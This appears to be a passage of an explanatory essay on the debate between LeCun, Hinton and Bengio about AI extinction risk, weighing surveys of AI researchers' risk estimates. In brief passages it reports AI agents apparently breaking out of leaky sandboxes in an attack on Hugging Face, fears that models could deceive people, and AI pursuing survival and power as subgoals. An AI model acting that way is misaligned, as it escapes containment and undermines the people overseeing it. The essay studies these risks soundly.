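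As of December 2026, LeCun looks very likely to lose the bet, which runs until June 2028. The leading AI systems are still built on language models. He can claim some credit, because these systems now reason through problems and carry out plans, as he said the successors to language models would. Bengio has argued that people should stop calling them language models, since developers now train them further to act as agents. But developers added these abilities by extending language models, which LeCun had expected them to abandon.

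LeCun later defended a weaker claim than his 2023 prediction. While still at Meta, he said that language models were useful and were a dead end only for reaching human-level AI, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. That claim may still prove true.

LeCun told The Hub that language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and that this would be a serious matter for anyone who believed they could reach human-level intelligence. He was calm partly because he expected something safer to replace them. That expectation becomes less reassuring the longer companies keep making language models more capable.

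But losing the bet wouldn't prove Hinton right about extinction. Byrnes also doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, but he still worried because he thought other methods might.

### LeCun since 2025

All three laureates appeared in London on 6 November 2025, on a panel of winners of the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. The other panelists were Jensen Huang, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. LeCun recalled a lunch with Hinton in 1985 at which the two could finish each other's sentences.

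The moderator asked how long it would take for machines to match human intelligence. Hinton thought that within 20 years a machine would always be able to beat a person in a debate. The transcript in The Singju Post appears to mix up the speakers after that. It attributes to Bengio the answer that human-level AI is "not going to be an event", which is almost exactly what LeCun had told The Hub in 2023. The speaker who gave that answer expected significant progress towards a new kind of AI in five to ten years and thought the rest would take longer than people think. The speaker labelled as LeCun, who sounds like Bengio, said that if current trends continue, AI could plan engineering tasks about as well as an employee within about five years, but that nobody should make big claims.

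If this reading is right, LeCun expected slower progress than Bengio did, but none of the three thought human-level AI was impossible or centuries away. They disagreed much less about when it would arrive than about how dangerous it would be.

By July 2026 LeCun had left Meta to found AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company is building "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that $1 billion has been raised for this work. LeCun now has a financial interest in language models being a dead end. He thought they were one before he founded the company, so the money doesn't explain his opinion, but it gives him a reason not to change his mind.

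LeCun still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He has become harsher about other people, calling Amodei "completely deluded" and saying that effective altruists working in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members are concerned about AI risk. These remarks come closer to calling the worry a fringe view than anything he is known to have said at the debate, though he was talking about Amodei and effective altruists, not Hinton or Bengio.

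In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and argued against slowing development. 박 (2026) reports his reasons in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun said today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that progress is gradual and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. His first reason is about today's systems, but Hinton's warning is about the coming decades. Fine-tuning a model's answers is also a limited safeguard once the model can act as an agent.

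When Forlini asked about the July attack on Hugging Face, LeCun said that OpenAI's agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He said such incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

LeCun may well be right about the cause. But in 2023 he told The Hub that engineers would develop AI safely by keeping early systems in a sandbox, where they could turn them off, and that dangerous machines would not come about through carelessness. By his own account, the labs have since been careless with the sandboxes. Engineers learned from the failures of early jet engines, but LeCun's comparison of AI to jet engines works as long as every AI failure is small enough to learn from, which Hinton and Bengio doubt.

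## How common the concern is among AI researchers

Manning's claim about a quiet majority and Jordan's account of the young researchers he meets were guesses about how common the concern is. Surveys can check these guesses, but the most recent one had no question about extinction, and the best one that did is three years old.

The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

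A catastrophe on that scale could leave billions of people alive, so the same experts should give a lower figure for extinction. But the question also leaves out existential catastrophes in which humans permanently lose control and few die. The panel isn't a sample of AI researchers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, and its expectations of AI's impact rose over the nine months to spring 2026.

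### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The best evidence on what AI researchers think about extinction comes from a survey in October 2023, four months after the Toronto debate. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working email addresses. Bengio was one of the respondents, and Grace and colleagues thank Tegmark in the acknowledgements for his help with the research.

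Almost all respondents estimated how likely the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

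| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because some respondents gave very high answers. If putting the risk at 10% or more counts as worry, then between 38% and 51% of respondents were worried, depending on the question, which is not a small minority. Manning could still be right that most researchers didn't share the alarm, since more than half gave less than 10% on three of the four questions. The claim on the Effective Altruism Forum that concern was dominant among experts holds only if 5% counts as concern. On the long-run question, 58%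 of respondents gave at least 5%.

LeCun's remark that "almost everyone" thinks superhuman AI can easily be made safe does not fit the survey results well. Grace and colleagues asked about the problem that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, and 57% of respondents rated it harder than other problems in AI. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But 55% also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently put the risk at 5% and think that most people who worry about it do so for bad reasons.

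Researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version October 2025) reports that the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Over the same period, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. The language models that alarmed Hinton and Bengio seem to have shortened researchers' timelines without making the field as a whole more worried.

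Grace and colleagues summarize surveys by other groups, which gave mixed results. In 2019 the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%. In 2022, 36% of respondents in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 17% were pessimistic about where AI would end up. That last figure comes closest to a small minority, but it counts only pessimists, and someone who expects things to go well can still worry about a 10% chance of disaster.

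In December 2024 AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with new charts and open-source code. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) showed that the timing forecasts depend on judgement calls, because analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The extinction answers are single percentages, so they don't depend on those choices. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 its results were still "coming soon", and none appear to have been published since.

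### Who answered

The most obvious objection to the 2023 survey is that 85% of the people contacted didn't take part. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that many unconcerned researchers never opened it. Suppose that 47% of respondents, but only 15% of everyone else, would put the risk at 10% or more. The share among all the researchers contacted would then be:

0.15 × 0.47 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.20

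The true share of worried researchers could be as low as a fifth, but only if those who ignored the survey email were about a third as likely to be worried as those who answered it.

Katja Grace's October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the gap is so large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%.

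This last point is a good answer to the suspicion that committed activists produced the result, but a weaker one to the suspicion that sceptics stayed away, since people who had thought hard about the subject and found it silly might have recognised the organisers. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The survey therefore under-represents two groups that are important to the dispute, although respondents in industry and academia gave the same median, 5%.

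For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from a much more self-selected group, people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Their median answer to an adapted version of the first extinction question was around 50% before the event, ten times the researchers' figure. Some of the difference may come from changes to the question and two more years of AI progress, rather than from self-selection.

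### What the percentages mean

Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, twice the median among those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. The general probability can't be the lower one, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that many of the answers were rough.

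*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes another 2023 study that found a bigger effect. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the researchers asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they asked for odds and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The participants were college graduates, not AI researchers.

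AI Impacts replies that someone who thought the chance was one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought more about the issue give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This reply is convincing for the many respondents who wrote 10% or more, but less so for those who wrote 5%, a natural answer for someone who has no idea but doesn't want to be dismissive.

AI Impacts also concedes that the question's combined wording makes it unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. It is therefore not fair to summarize the result as "half of AI researchers think there is a 10% chance of extinction", although the question's wording does suit the broader idea of existential risk.

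*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* first listed Bengio's 10 to 50% as a risk of catastrophe, but the question had been about superhuman AI. If superhuman AI had a 50% chance of arriving and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be 5%, not 50%. The show of hands was also a poor method, because people in a room can see how their colleagues are voting. Quoting a number like this accurately requires knowing what the question was and who answered it.

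### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI but have no special skill at forecasting. The respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

One of the respondents' forecasts already looks badly wrong. They expected it to take 27 years, until 2050, before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The survey question required the AI to work without further human input, so the proof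 may not meet its exact terms, but 2050 was clearly much too late. The error doesn't show that the respondents also underestimated the risk of extinction, but it does show that publishing in machine learning doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about the field, let alone about extinction.

In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, gave a median 0.38% chance. Superforecasters have mostly earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, so it's hard to say which group deserves more trust on this question.

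AI researchers may also be unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those emailed. Most were academics, largely recruited from authors at one big machine learning conference, and ten were safety researchers. One of the ideas they were asked about was "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's and Bengio's point that AI systems may pursue survival and power as subgoals. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better.

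Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his data support this only modestly. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Familiarity had almost no correlation with believing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than reading leading to worry, and the few safety researchers in the sample could account for part of the pattern. Field also gave his respondents short passages to read, some arguing that AI is dangerous, and their opinions barely changed.

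The researchers in his sample are also hard to sort into worried and unworried. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### The people who build AI

Jordan blamed the fear on young company employees. But Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science,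 put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

These statements show that some people who build advanced AI are afraid of it, but they are much weaker evidence of how many are. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, which attracts worried people. Fortune (2026) also reported Marks's remark about seniority, but both reports rely on his impression alone. In the 2023 survey, which covered mostly academics, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

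Staff at top AI labs were already worried about safety by March 2024, when *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on their concerns. The worry seems to have spread or deepened since. In November 2026, Mills cited more than two dozen sources who said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. One researcher feared that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

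Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but they spoke anonymously and the reporter didn't choose them at random. A person can also think a model is too dangerous to release, for example because it would help hackers, without expecting human extinction. Anthropic told Mills it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases.

Of the groups Field compared, industry staff agreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 36% of them wanted human-level or better AI as fast as possible, against 23% of academics. But he had only 18 industry respondents, and they may not have worked at the companies with the most advanced models. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation in their favour. That motive is more plausible for an executive than for Coxon, who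 had resigned.

Nobody appears to have published an anonymous survey of staff at the leading AI companies with an invitation as vague as the one AI Impacts used. Such a survey could test Marks's claim about seniority.
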